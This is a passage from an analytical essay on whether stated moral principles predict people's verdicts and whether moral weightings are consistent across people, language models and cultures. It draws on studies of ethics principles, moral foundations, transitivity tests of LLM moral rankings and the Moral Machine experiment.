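| | Non-maleficence | Justice | Autonomy | Beneficence | Truth-telling | Confidentiality | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-maleficence | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |
| Justice | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Beneficence | 1 | 1 | 1/7 | 1 | 5 | 1/5 | 0.11 |
| Truth-telling | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/5 | 0.06 |
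| Confidentiality | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.19 |

If Person A were perfectly consistent, every cell would equal the row's weight divided by the column's weight. Real answers rarely fit together so neatly, so the method looks for weights *w* that satisfy

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₆w₆ = λ × (the row's own weight)

in every row, where the *a*s are the row's six cells and λ is the same number throughout. The program can start with equal weights, calculate the left-hand side for each row, rescale the six results so that they add up to 1, and repeat until the weights stop changing. With Person A's final weights, the autonomy row gives 0.17 + 3 × 0.20 + 0.27 + 7 × 0.11 + 0.06 + 0.19 = 2.06. All six rows together give about 7.76, and 2.06 / 7.76 is 0.27, the weight of autonomy again.

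λ would be 6 for perfectly consistent answers, and it rises as the answers become less consistent. Saaty's consistency ratio expresses this rise on a scale from 0 (perfectly consistent) to 1 (no better than random). Person A preferred autonomy to justice and justice to non-maleficence, each with a strength of 3. This implies a strong preference for autonomy over non-maleficence, but Person A rated those two as equal. Person A's ratio is about 0.28. Saaty recommends a limit of 0.10, and the average in Page's sample was 0.32. However, the average weights stayed the same when she removed the most inconsistent students.

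Non-maleficence had the largest average weight, at 0.25. Justice, autonomy and confidentiality had 0.16 each, beneficence 0.15 and truth-telling 0.12. Individual weights varied a lot. One student gave non-maleficence 0.48 and confidentiality 0.02, while another gave them 0.07 and 0.47. If weights determine verdicts, these two students should often have disagreed about the cases.

The students had judged four cases before they compared the principles. These were a dispute over IVF, the Jehovah's Witnesses blood transfusion case, a conflict between a doctor's right to confidentiality and possible harm to future patients, and a case about a patient's right to end their own life. They rated how ethical the action in each case was, from 1 to 7, and indicated whether they would do the same.

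None of the 24 correlations between the six weights and the four ethical ratings was statistically significant. They ranged from −0.17 to 0.12. The weights did not correlate significantly with the students' stated intentions either. In three of the cases, Page names two principles that conflict, and the weights of those two principles should have mattered most.

| Case | Correlations between weights and ratings |
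| --- | --- |
| Blood transfusion | Beneficence 0.06, autonomy −0.01 |
| Doctor's confidentiality | Confidentiality 0.07, non-maleficence 0.01 |
| End of life | Autonomy 0.12, non-maleficence −0.02 |

Page's published figures imply that the gap between two weights predicted verdicts hardly better than either weight alone, with correlations of about 0.04, 0.03 and 0.09 respectively, even though one might expect a verdict to depend on the gap.

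Page concludes that people say they value these principles but do not use them directly when they decide. She suggests that the details of a case may change how people weight the principles, so that their general weighting no longer matters. In support, she cites Landau and Osmo's study of Israeli social workers, in which 45% ranked the protection of life first but the importance they gave to principles changed from case to case. She thinks the deeper problem is that nobody has a good model of how people use principles.

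This explanation is plausible, but her study did not test it. She never asked the students how they understood the principles in each case, so the results are equally consistent with students reweighting the principles and with students ignoring them. With only 94 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be statistically significant, so she could easily have missed a weaker one. Psychology students may also answer more casually than doctors who would treat these patients, and four cases with one rating each give limited evidence of anyone's moral judgement.

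Page found no correlation between students' stated principles and their verdicts, which makes the order of the tasks less of a concern. Students who had just judged the cases might have adjusted their stated principles to match their verdicts, but that would have created a correlation.

### Moral foundations and sacrificial dilemmas

Studies of sacrificial dilemmas, in which killing one person would save several, give more support to the idea that the principles people endorse predict their verdicts. In a survey of 307 people, those who endorsed the harm and purity foundations more strongly were less willing to accept the sacrifice, and those who endorsed group loyalty were more willing. Harm and purity explained similar amounts of the variation in willingness.

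The role of purity is surprising, since the victims in these dilemmas are in danger rather than disgusting. The link with harm could also have run the other way, because someone who reads care as saving as many lives as possible should favour the sacrifice. The result suggests that people who score high on this foundation tend to read it as a reason not to kill. A programmer who knew only that someone gave care a large weight could therefore have predicted the wrong verdict.

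Crone and Laham (2017), in *Utilitarian preferences or action preferences*, point out that in the standard dilemmas, saving more people always requires action, while the alternative is to do nothing. A person who refuses to push a stranger off a bridge may think killing is wrong even to save five lives, or may be reluctant to intervene. A moral foundation that predicts such refusals could therefore be linked to either attitude. Accident dilemmas have the same problem if swerving always saves more people than staying on course.

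A single verdict can also hide two strong, opposing concerns. *Sensitivity to moral principles predicts both deontological and utilitarian response tendencies* combines five studies, with 1,218 participants in total, on three principles: that causing harm is worse than allowing it, that direct harm is worse than indirect harm, and that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect of helping others. People who were more sensitive to these principles were more reluctant to cause harm, but they also cared more about achieving the best outcome. If both tendencies are strong, they can nearly cancel out, as in Flanigan and Si's choice between one's mother and 1,000 other people. A weak correlation between a principle and a verdict therefore does not prove that the principle had no influence.

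Narrower principles should predict verdicts better. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* argues that verdicts on these dilemmas do seem to track how far people endorse "instrumental harm", meaning harming some people for the greater good. But asking whether someone accepts harming one person to save five is close to asking for the verdict itself, and the answer offers little guidance on other dilemmas, such as whether a car should protect its own passengers.

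### Agreement about particular wrongs

If people's verdicts follow the principles they endorse, groups that endorse different principles should also disagree about particular acts. Comparing liberals with conservatives tests this, because on the standard questionnaire liberals mostly emphasise care and fairness, while conservatives give similar importance to all five original foundations.

Blumenau and Lauderdale (2023), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, asked 1,598 people in Britain and 2,375 in the United States to compare concrete wrongs, using 74 short scenes that each showed a violation of one moral foundation. One comparison was between a man who lies about how many days he has taken off work and a man who leaves his dog out in the rain as a punishment. Respondents chose which act was worse or said that the two were about the same. In a second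 experiment, 2,321 Americans made the same kind of comparison between abstract statements from the moral foundations questionnaire. Blumenau and Lauderdale analysed both experiments with a version of the Bradley-Terry model.

People on the left and right ranked the concrete wrongs almost identically. The correlation between their rankings was 0.94 in Britain and 0.91 in the United States, and 0.82 between Americans who called themselves strongly liberal and strongly conservative. For the abstract statements, the correlation between left and right was only 0.37, and between strongly liberal and strongly conservative Americans it was 0.05. The estimates for the abstract statements are rough because there were only 30 statements, but the contrast is large.

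Conservatives said authority and loyalty were central to their morality, yet on average they judged violations of care and fairness to be worse. Liberals placed little importance on sanctity in the abstract but objected to degrading acts about as much as conservatives did. Loyalty was a partial exception, because liberals and conservatives differed by a similar amount in both experiments, but everyone judged the disloyal acts much less wrong than the uncaring ones.

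These results show that a group's stated principles can be a poor guide to its verdicts, but they don't show that people give those principles the same weights. Some of the acts were much worse than others, and a large difference in severity can outweigh a difference in weights. Suppose one person gives care a weight of 0.5 and loyalty 0.2, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.4. If a cruel act has a severity of 0.9 and a disloyal one 0.2, both people will judge the cruel act worse, the first by 0.45 to 0.04 and the second by 0.27 to 0.08. If both acts have a severity of 0.5, the first person will still judge the cruel act worse, by 0.25 to 0.10, but the second will judge the disloyal act worse, by 0.20 to 0.15. Different weights therefore matter most when the options are about equally bad, as they often are in accident dilemmas, where people die on either path.

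The two experiments also used different people, so Blumenau and Lauderdale could not check whether an individual's principles predicted their verdicts. They report that Scott Clifford and colleagues, who wrote the original scenes, found a broad correlation between people's ratings of the scenes and their questionnaire answers. Clifford's participants rated acts one at a time and were all aged 18 to 40, which may explain part of the difference.

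Most of the scenes also have nothing to do with politics. Blumenau and Lauderdale defend this choice by arguing that people's views on an issue such as abortion may come from their party rather than their moral intuitions. The choice is reasonable in a test of intuitions, but it means their results do not predict agreement on issues that have become political, as the rules for self-driving cars might.

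The foundation an act violated also explained only 38% of the variation in how bad the acts seemed in Britain, and 31% in the United States. The rest depended on the particular act, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a weight for each foundation largely determines the verdict.

### Declared values and everyday choices

The most recent of these tests, *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), compared people's answers to a questionnaire with their choices in 3,000 everyday situations taken from requests for advice on Reddit. It measured the ten values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which include security, achievement, tradition, benevolence and power. These are broad goals in life rather than moral foundations, and some, such as hedonism, are hardly moral concerns, so the study is only indirect evidence about principles such as care and fairness.

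For each situation, two language models wrote one possible action for each of the ten values. Huang and colleagues grouped these actions into questions with four options, and each option expressed a different value. They kept the answers of 47 Americans who passed enough attention checks. Each participant filled in the questionnaire and then worked through more than 100 situations. The researchers put the same questions to ten language models from American and Chinese companies.

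The correlation between declared values and choices was 0.41 for people and 0.32 for the models. Huang and colleagues call this a "knowledge-action gap". But the human figure appears to compare group averages on ten values, which makes it a poor measure of whether individuals act on what they say. With only ten values, the usual confidence interval around 0.41 runs from about −0.3 to 0.8, so the difference between people and models is far too small to interpret.

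The options may also have differed in how sensible they were. On average, people's choices and the models' choices correlated at 0.99, although individuals varied widely. If someone asks how to make peace with their sister, an option expressing benevolence will usually be better advice than one expressing power, even for a person who wants power. Choices would then depend on the quality of the advice as well as values, so the questionnaire could not predict them well.

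When Huang and colleagues told four of the models to pick the action that best expressed a named value, the models picked the intended one 88.7% of the time, so a general failure to match actions to values does not explain their weak correlation. Accuracy fell somewhat when the models were told to answer as a person who held that value, by up to 6.6% for one value in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model can therefore be good at identifying which action expresses a value even if that value has little influence on its other choices.

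### Why the link might be weak

These studies leave three possible explanations for a weak link between principles and verdicts. The questionnaires may measure people's principles badly, people may read the same principle differently in different cases, or their verdicts may not come from the principles at all.

Poor measurement is part of the problem. Two methods used on Page's students within an hour gave different results about which principles they valued. When the students ranked the six principles directly, 50% put justice in their top two and 51% put confidentiality in their bottom two, but in the pairwise comparisons both principles had the same average weight of 0.16.

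Psychologists often judge a questionnaire by its reliability, estimated from how closely the answers to related questions agree, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. In the Polish study *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, the moral foundations questionnaire had a reliability of only 0.61 for care and 0.56 for fairness. In another sample, *Latent Profile Analysis of Moral Foundations* reports much better figures, from 0.78 for care to 0.91 for sanctity. The effect on a correlation is roughly

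observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the verdicts)

If the true correlation between fairness and some set of verdicts is 0.5, and the verdicts have a reliability of 0.7, researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.31 using the Polish reliability figure for fairness, and about 0.37 using the other sample's figure of 0.80. Poor measurement can therefore make a moderate correlation look weak, but it is less convincing as the whole explanation of Page's results. To reduce a true correlation of 0.5 to 0.12, the highest she found, both measures would need a reliability of only about 0.24, unless chance also lowered the observed correlation.

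Low reliability can be a sign that people read a principle in more than one way. One of the questions about care in the Polish study asks whether it can ever be right to kill a human being. A compassionate person who supports euthanasia could score high on the other care questions and low on this one. Blumenau and Lauderdale make a similar point about respect for authority, which might bring to mind a child who is rude to a parent or a soldier who disobeys an order. Two people can give the principle the same rating while thinking of different acts.

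If shifting readings are the main problem, people's views about a principle in the particular case should predict their verdicts much better than their general endorsement of it. Some evidence supports this. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) reports that seeing an act as unjust contributed more to judging it wrong than seeing it as any other kind of violation, and that some of the five foundations added little of their own. People could also see the same act as violating several principles at once. But people may call an act unjust because they already feel it is wrong.

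The more radical explanation fits Haidt's view that people mostly use reasoning to defend intuitions they already have. Conservatives might emphasise authority on a questionnaire because it supports their politics, and then judge a cruel act by how cruel it feels. Their verdicts could still follow a pattern, though perhaps not the principles they report. Kim and colleagues predicted people's choices in accident dilemmas from their earlier choices, which would be impossible if the verdicts were random.

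Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people, before they see any particular accident, what each principle means in a certain kind of accident and how much it counts there. They could then test these weights on new cases over several days, with enough questions to measure the verdicts reliably. If the weights predicted the verdicts well, the problem with earlier studies was probably that their questions were too general. If the weights still predicted poorly, cars programmed to follow people's stated principles would often make choices that those same people rejected.

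## Whether competing principles can be weighed consistently

A programmer who distrusts stated principles can ignore them and infer weights from people's verdicts alone. But weights can reproduce a set of verdicts only if the verdicts are consistent with one another. A machine that adds up weighted scores is always consistent in this sense, but the people whose verdicts supply the weights may not be. Language models, which give moral verdicts without explicit weights for moral principles, may also be inconsistent.

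### What a ranking requires

The minimum for any ranking is transitivity: if A is at least as wrong as B, and B as C, then A is at least as wrong as C. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, illustrate a failure of transitivity with three military targets. Striking any of them would help the operation equally, but each strike violates a different principle:

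- Striking target A forces civilians to watch soldiers die, which violates care for people's feelings.
- Striking target B destroys an ally's tanks, which violates loyalty.
- Striking target C destroys a religious site, which violates sanctity.

Suppose a commander judges that striking target A is worse than striking B, striking B is worse than striking C, and striking C is worse than striking A. The commander may have a sensible reason for each judgement, but no ranking can contain all three, because striking A would have to be worse than itself. Changing the weights of care, loyalty and sanctity cannot reproduce these judgements, because any set of weights gives each strike a single total, and totals can't form a cycle.

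Acting on such judgements can also waste resources. The commander would switch from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A, each time to avoid the worse strike. If every switch used some fuel, the commander would end up with the original target and less fuel. Economists and philosophers call this a money pump.

Transitivity is a demanding condition when there are many options. Seven kinds of violation make 21 pairs, and someone who has to pick the worse act in every pair can answer in 2,097,152 ways. Only 5,040 of these, or 0.24%, are transitive, meaning that they fit a single ranking of the seven.

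### Rankings with noise

People sometimes answer the same question differently on different occasions, so a single circle among their answers may be a slip. Researchers therefore test the probabilities of people's choices. Wasson and colleagues use three models, each of which describes a different way for a person with transitive preferences to give varying answers:

- Loose ranking (the "weak utility model"): the person has one ranking and follows it at least half the time on every pair.
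- Strict ranking (the "high certainty model"): the person has one ranking and follows it at least nine times in ten on every pair.
- Mixture (the "general random utility model"): the person has several rankings and draws one of them for each answer. The probability of judging x worse than y is the total probability of the rankings that put x above y.

Anyone who fits the strict ranking also fits the loose one, but the loose ranking and the mixture are independent of each other. Suppose someone picks x over y as the worse act with probability 0.6, y over z with probability 0.6, and x over z with probability 0.4. A single ranking would have to put x above y and y above z, and therefore x above z. But this person picks z over x 60% of the time, so even the loose ranking fails. The following mixture gives exactly the right probabilities:

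| Ranking, worst act first | Probability of drawing it |
| --- | --- |
| x, y, z | 0.4 |
| y, z, x | 0.2 |
| z, x, y | 0.2 |
| z, y, x | 0.2 |

The first and third rankings put x above y, for a total of 0.6. The first and second put y above z, also for a total of 0.6. Only the first puts x above z.

The opposite can happen too. If someone always picks x over y, always picks y over z, and picks x over z half the time, the loose ranking fits. The mixture does not, because every ranking in it would have to put x above y and y above z, and so x above z every time. In general, a mixture requires

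P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

for every three options. The first example gives 0.8 and the second gives 1.5. With more than five options, these conditions are no longer enough, and a program has to check whether the probabilities are a weighted average of all the possible rankings.

The choice of test affects who counts as irrational. *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, by Kalenscher and colleagues, used an index to identify people with intransitive preferences. In a commentary, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) argued that this index was not based on any model of how people choose, and they reclassified the study's participants using the loose ranking and the mixture.

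Someone can pass the looser tests without weighing principles carefully. A person who tossed a fair coin for every answer would fit both the loose ranking and the mixture, because an equal mixture of all the rankings gives a probability of 0.5 for every pair. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't test transitivity, since it assumes that each option has one score. Given the probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, it would assign x, y and z equal scores, as if the person had no preference among them.

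### Twenty-eight people and a war

Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, applied these tests to the moral choices of 28 people. Everyone's answers fitted both the loose ranking and the mixture, but the strict ranking fitted poorly. The mixture did best in a statistical comparison, which suggests that people's priorities shift from one judgement to the next but are transitive each time.

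The sample is small but still informative. If one person in ten had circular preferences and the tests always detected them, all 28 participants would pass only about 5% of the time. The participants did not share a ranking, though. Regenwetter and colleagues describe the differences as extreme, although Wasson and colleagues report that most participants ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. To represent one of these people faithfully, a program would therefore need a range of weights and a rule for choosing among them when the person's rankings gave different verdicts.

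Most experiments on moral dilemmas allow only extreme answers, such as killing one person or letting five die. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) used a dilemma that also allows compromises. Country A is certain to win a war against country B. If it uses only conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers will die but almost no civilians. If it kills 4 million civilians by bombing, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. It can also choose an option in between, where every four civilians killed will save about six soldiers.

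The 1,745 participants each judged 21 scenarios with different numbers, then judged them again with a change in the story. In one round, the civilians opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Overall, 71% of participants chose a compromise at least once.

The first of Guzmán and colleagues' two consistency tests compared participants' answers across the two rounds. Civilians' support for the war, if it matters morally, should never lead someone to sacrifice fewer of them, and the fact that soldiers volunteered should never lead someone to sacrifice more civilians to save them. Of the participants, 69% met these requirements in all 21 scenarios. Guzmán and colleagues also simulated participants by drawing each answer at random from the real answers to that scenario, and fewer than 1% of the simulated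 participants met the requirements throughout. However, 367 of the real participants gave the same extreme answer every time, so they could not contradict themselves. Among the other 1,378, 62% were consistent in every scenario.

The second test checked for contradictions within a round. Suppose someone chooses outcome P when they could have had something better than Q for both civilians and soldiers, which implies that they consider P more right than Q. If they later choose Q when they could have had something better than P for both groups, they contradict themselves. The test also covers longer chains of such comparisons, so it checks transitivity. Between 71% and 78% of participants, depending on the version of the story, made no contradictions, whereas random answers produced a median of 61 contradictions. Even among participants who compromised, about six in ten made none.

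The participants' average answers closely fitted a formula in which c is the number of civilians spared, s the number of soldiers saved, and α the weight of civilians. With its exponents rounded, it is

rightness = √(α × c) + √((1 − α) × s)

The estimated α was 0.61 when neither group was willing and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. The formula gives these totals for five of the possible ways to end the war described above.

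| Civilians spared (millions) | Soldiers saved (millions) | Neither group willing | Soldiers volunteered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | 1.56 | 1.79 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.12 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.19 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 2.11 | 1.84 |
| 0 | 6 | 1.53 | 1.10 |

The best option is to spare 2 million civilians if neither group was willing, and 3 million if the soldiers had volunteered. A simple weighted sum could never single out a compromise here, because it trades lives in one group against lives in the other at a fixed rate. The square roots make this possible because they count the first million lives saved in a group for more than the last.

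These results are good evidence that many people can weigh two concerns consistently, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Both concerns were measured in lives, and participants saw the same story repeatedly with only the numbers changed. Someone who always halved the deaths on each side would also look consistent, apart from rounding, without weighing anything. Most participants can't have done this, because on average they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. But care, loyalty and sanctity have no common unit, and a car's designers would have to compare principles that people never see as numbers side by side.

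### Verdicts that depend on the question

People who weigh principles consistently when answering one kind of question may not do so across different kinds. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) compared directly killing one person to save many others with indirectly killing one person to save a few. People judged the direct killing worse when they rated each act by itself, but judged the indirect killing worse when they saw the two together. This reversal also occurred when the same people judged the acts in both ways. The six studies had 719 participants in total.

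One explanation is that people can easily judge how gruesome an act is without comparing it to another, but find the number of lives saved easier to judge next to another number. This matters for accident dilemmas because surveys often show two crashes side by side, while the public would usually hear about one real crash at a time. People could therefore help choose a rule and then be appalled the first time a car followed it.

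Landy and colleagues found another reversal with a method called matching, in which people fill in a missing number to make two options equally good. In Lemli and Landy (2025), *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, the options are cancer treatments. In an example with invented numbers, treatment A saves 50% of patients but leaves them with painful sores, while B saves 44% and removes the sores. In a choice task, people say which is more ethical to fund. In a matching task, A's survival rate is blank, and people fill in the rate that would make the two equally ethical. Someone who writes 47% implies that A, at 50%, is the more ethical option.

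Excluding ties, people who chose between the treatments or rated them preferred the more effective one in 60% of cases, compared with 85% for people who did the matching task. Lemli and Landy excluded 102 people who had failed a simple comprehension question, so the 149 who remained may have been more careful than the general public. The same shift appeared in a second study, in which 138 students did both kinds of task about two weeks apart.

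A program that learned from choices would thus give suffering more weight than one that learned from matching, even if the same people provided both sets of answers about the same treatments. One reason to trust the matching task is that it makes people think about how much survival is worth how much pain, but it also draws attention to survival, the attribute with the missing number, and may make people overlook what the pain would be like. Collecting more answers of either kind would not settle which weight is right.

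The available options can also change a verdict. In one experiment in *Ethical choice reversals* (Hao and Lewis, 2024), students choose a rescue plan for a small town hit by a hurricane. Plan A has a 40% chance of saving 25 people, and plan B a 30% chance of saving 33, so the expected number saved is about 10 either way. A third plan, the decoy, has either a 40% chance of saving 22 people, which makes it clearly worse than A, or a 25% chance of saving 33, which makes it clearly worse than B.

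The decoy should make no difference, since nobody has good reason to choose it. But students were more likely to choose A when the decoy was worse than A, and B when it was worse than B. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. Most of the 51 participants' choices did not change with the decoy, but when a student did switch between A and B, the switch usually followed the decoy. It did so in 84% of switches when the decoy was worse than its neighbour in one respect and 76% when it was worse in both, but only 33% when it was worse than both A and B. Hao and Lewis also found the effect in other dilemmas, such as which prisoner to release, though its strength varied.

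Even a fixed mixture of rankings cannot explain this pattern, because no sensible ranking puts the decoy first, so adding it cannot change how often A or B comes first. The 28 people's transitive choices do not rule out the effect, because pairwise comparisons never include a third option. Hao and Lewis suggest that such reversals may come from a reasonable strategy for people with limited ability to calculate. Little was at stake in these switches, since A and B were almost equally good, but in an accident dilemma two nearly equal options can mean the deaths of different people. If a planner learned its weights from choices among several paths, those weights might partly reflect which bad paths were included.

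### Five language models

Wasson and colleagues tested language models for transitivity. They used short scenes from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, each showing a violation of one of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. They sorted the scenes into six blocks from most to least severe, with one scene per principle in each block, and asked the models which scene in each pair was morally worse. They asked every question twice, reversing the order of the scenes.

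The models had to answer "1" or "2". Before a language model produces a word, it calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, so the team could read the probability of each answer directly instead of asking a question many times. A choice set is one model's 21 probabilities for one block in one order of presentation. There are 12 choice sets per model and 60 in all. The table shows how many fitted each test.

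| Language model | Loose ranking | Strict ranking | Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

Failing the mixture test doesn't always mean that the model's answers were confused. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.92 fit a strict ranking very well, but they fail the mixture test because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.92 is 1.06, slightly over the limit of 1. At least three of the choice sets that fitted the strict ranking failed the mixture test.

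The effect of presentation order is harder to excuse. Reversing the order of the scenes changed the ranking, or the set of circular judgements, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one order, Grok ranked a woman who deliberately runs over a squirrel as the worst offender in the fourth block, and a coach's wife who sponsors a bake sale for his rival team as the least bad. When only the order was reversed, it ranked the bake sale as worse than killing the squirrel.

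Averaging hid most of this inconsistency. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles, four of the five models fitted both the loose ranking and the mixture, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last. But averaging can make circular answers look orderly. For example, a model might pick x over y, y over z and z over x with a probability of 0.9 each in one order of presentation, and 0.1 each in the other. Each set of answers is circular, but the averages are all 0.5, which fits the loose ranking and the mixture perfectly.

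Wasson and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they call the average ranking an artefact and say that it matched none of the individual rankings. In their detailed results, GPT-5.2 produced exactly its average ranking in the fourth block, in both orders. Averaging over both orders is also a standard way to cancel a bias towards the first or second answer, so it may reveal a real tendency. But someone who asks a language model for moral advice normally asks once, in one order, and gets an answer that includes the bias.

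The results do not show that people are more consistent than language models. Researchers have to estimate a person's probabilities from a limited number of answers, so they must allow for chance when testing people, whereas the tests of the language models used exact probabilities. Wasson and colleagues mention the study of 28 people as an example of pooling answers across questions. If that study did pool its answers, the fairest comparison is with the models' averages, which mostly passed too.

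The test also has limits. The models answered without reasoning beforehand, and other research has found that language models can reach different conclusions when they reason in writing first. The team queried these models between January and April 2026, and all five companies have since released newer ones. The team could not test Anthropic's Claude because the necessary probabilities are not available for it.

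The scenes within a block also differed in severity. In every block, people had rated the violation of physical care as worse than the violation of loyalty. In the third block, for instance, they had given 3.2 out of 5 to a scene in which a woman throws her cat across the room, and 2.0 to one in which an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. A model could therefore rank physical care first because the cruelty was more serious, without giving care any extra weight. This does not affect the tests of transitivity, which depend only on whether the seven scenes in a block fit into some order. If anything, large differences in severity should have made an order easier to find.

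### Whether "better than" has to be transitive

The philosopher Larry Temkin argues that some circles may be correct rather than mistaken, because the relation "better than" may itself be intransitive. His argument starts with a year of agony. Two years of very slightly milder pain seem worse, and four years of pain that is slightly milder again seem worse still. If the series continues long enough, it ends with an enormously long life that contains nothing worse than a mild ache. Each step seems to make things worse, yet most people would say that the mild ache is much better than the year of agony.

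Temkin argues that the considerations that matter can depend on which options we compare. If two pains are similar in intensity, the longer one is worse, but agony is worse than a mild ache no matter how long the ache lasts. If he is right, agony has no fixed score that applies in every comparison, and a weighted sum would misrepresent morality even if its weights were perfect.

Someone who wants to keep transitivity has to reject at least one of these judgements. They could say that a long enough ache is worse than a year of agony, and that people deny this only because they cannot imagine such a long time. Or they could say that at some point in the series, the milder pain is better despite lasting longer. Both answers are uncomfortable, but most people find it at least as uncomfortable to accept that A can be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

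The economist Robin Hanson replies differently in *Intransitivity Is Invisible*. He argues that moral intuitions must contain many errors, because they vary with the person, the culture and the wording of the question. These errors would produce some circles even if the truth were transitive. Since most of our intuitions do fit a ranking, any particular circle is best explained by a mistake in one of its judgements.

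Hanson's appeal to error works well against scattered circles in people's preferences, and the study supports it, since noisy transitive preferences were enough to explain the choices of all 28 people. It is less convincing against Temkin's series. Random errors should produce circles in both directions, but people tend to go round Temkin's series in the same direction, and the circle remains when they think about it carefully. Hanson would need to show that the error is systematic, for example that people consistently underestimate very long durations.

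Hanson's post also quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks that many moral comparisons have no right answer and that a ranking is only sometimes available. On this view, we could leave some pairs unranked instead of accepting a circular ranking. The commander choosing between a tank and a temple might then be permitted to strike either. A machine could handle this with a list of acceptable options, but it would still need a way to pick one.

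Temkin thinks that a new alternative can make different considerations relevant. His view does not justify changing a verdict because a decoy was added or because two scenes were shown in a different order. A decoy rescue plan that is simply worse than another adds no new consideration, and neither does reordering the scenes.

### Consistent but wrong

Even if transitivity is a requirement, it proves little about whether a ranking is right. All 5,040 possible rankings of the seven violations are transitive, including those that put disloyalty first and physical harm last. A program that judged acts by the alphabetical order of their names would never contradict itself. If a set of questions always listed the principles in the same order, a language model that always picked the first option would appear to have a perfectly transitive ranking, but reversing the order would reverse the ranking.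 Wasson and colleagues treat transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for weighing values competently.

Criticising a consistent ranking requires a standard with moral content. *Are Moral Judgments Rational?* (2025), a handbook chapter, adopts utilitarianism as its standard and looks for conflicts between people's moral decisions and their consequences. Someone who is entirely consistent can still fail this standard, which the chapter does not directly defend.

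In the war dilemma, participants whose answers were consistent could still disagree widely. Some always refused to sacrifice any civilians, and others always sacrificed as many as it took to save every soldier. In the version with 6 million soldiers at risk, the two groups disagreed about whether to kill 4 million people.

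## Whether the weightings differ between cultures

Disagreements of this kind arise within every country. A carmaker that sells worldwide also needs to know whether weightings differ between cultures, because if they do, a single set of weights would suit some countries much better than others.

Suppose that in the dilemma of the car with failed brakes, most people in country A want the car to swerve, and most people in country B want it to stay on course and kill the three elderly pedestrians. There are at least four possible explanations:

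- They hold different principles. People in B may think that crossing against a signal is morally wrong, while people in A see it as no moral matter at all.
- They read the same principle differently. Both may want to save life, but people in A count lives and people in B count years of life.
- They weigh the same principles differently. Both may think it matters who accepted a risk and who broke a rule, but people in B give the broken rule more weight.
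- They differ in how willing they are to act. Both may think it would be better if the pedestrians lived, but people in B are reluctant to cause a death by intervening.

The explanation matters in practice because people who only dislike intervening themselves may not object to a car that swerves, while people who count years of life would still object. But the four explanations can produce the same tally of verdicts, so researchers need a study designed to tell them apart.

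### The Moral Machine experiment

Awad and colleagues launched the Moral Machine website in June 2016. By December 2017 they had collected 39.6 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The site was available in ten languages. Visitors saw two pictures, one of a car staying on course and one of it swerving, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each outcome killed between one and five characters, from a set of 20 that included babies, doctors, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats.

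The experiment tested nine factors. Each session of 13 dilemmas included two about each of the following six, plus one entirely random dilemma:

- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- the young or the old
- women or men
- fit people or less fit people
- people of higher or lower social status

In every dilemma, the software also randomly set the other three factors: which group the car would hit if it stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This made young characters no more likely than old ones to be passengers or to be obeying the signal, so these factors cannot explain why people spared the young.

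The team measured each factor's influence by its average marginal component effect (AMCE), the difference the factor makes to the probability that people spare a group, averaged over all the other factors. The AMCE for age was 0.49, meaning that people were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Because sparing one group meant killing the other, people spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older about 25%. An effect of 0 would mean that age made no difference, and an effect of 1 that people always spared the young.

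People's three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The German ethics commission's rules would forbid a car to act on the preference for the young. People also had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people, people of higher status and people crossing legally. When a single character was set against an adult man or woman, people were most likely to spare a baby, a girl, a boy or a pregnant woman, and less likely to spare a criminal than a dog.

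These effects are averages, so they are not quite weights. Suppose people in one country spare the younger group 75% of the time whether or not it is crossing legally, while people in another spare it 90% of the time when it is crossing legally and 60% when it is not. Both countries have an AMCE of 0.50 for age, but in the second, age matters more for people who obey the signal, which is the kind of interaction Kagan described. A country where three-quarters of people always spare the young and the rest always spare the old would also have an AMCE of 0.50.

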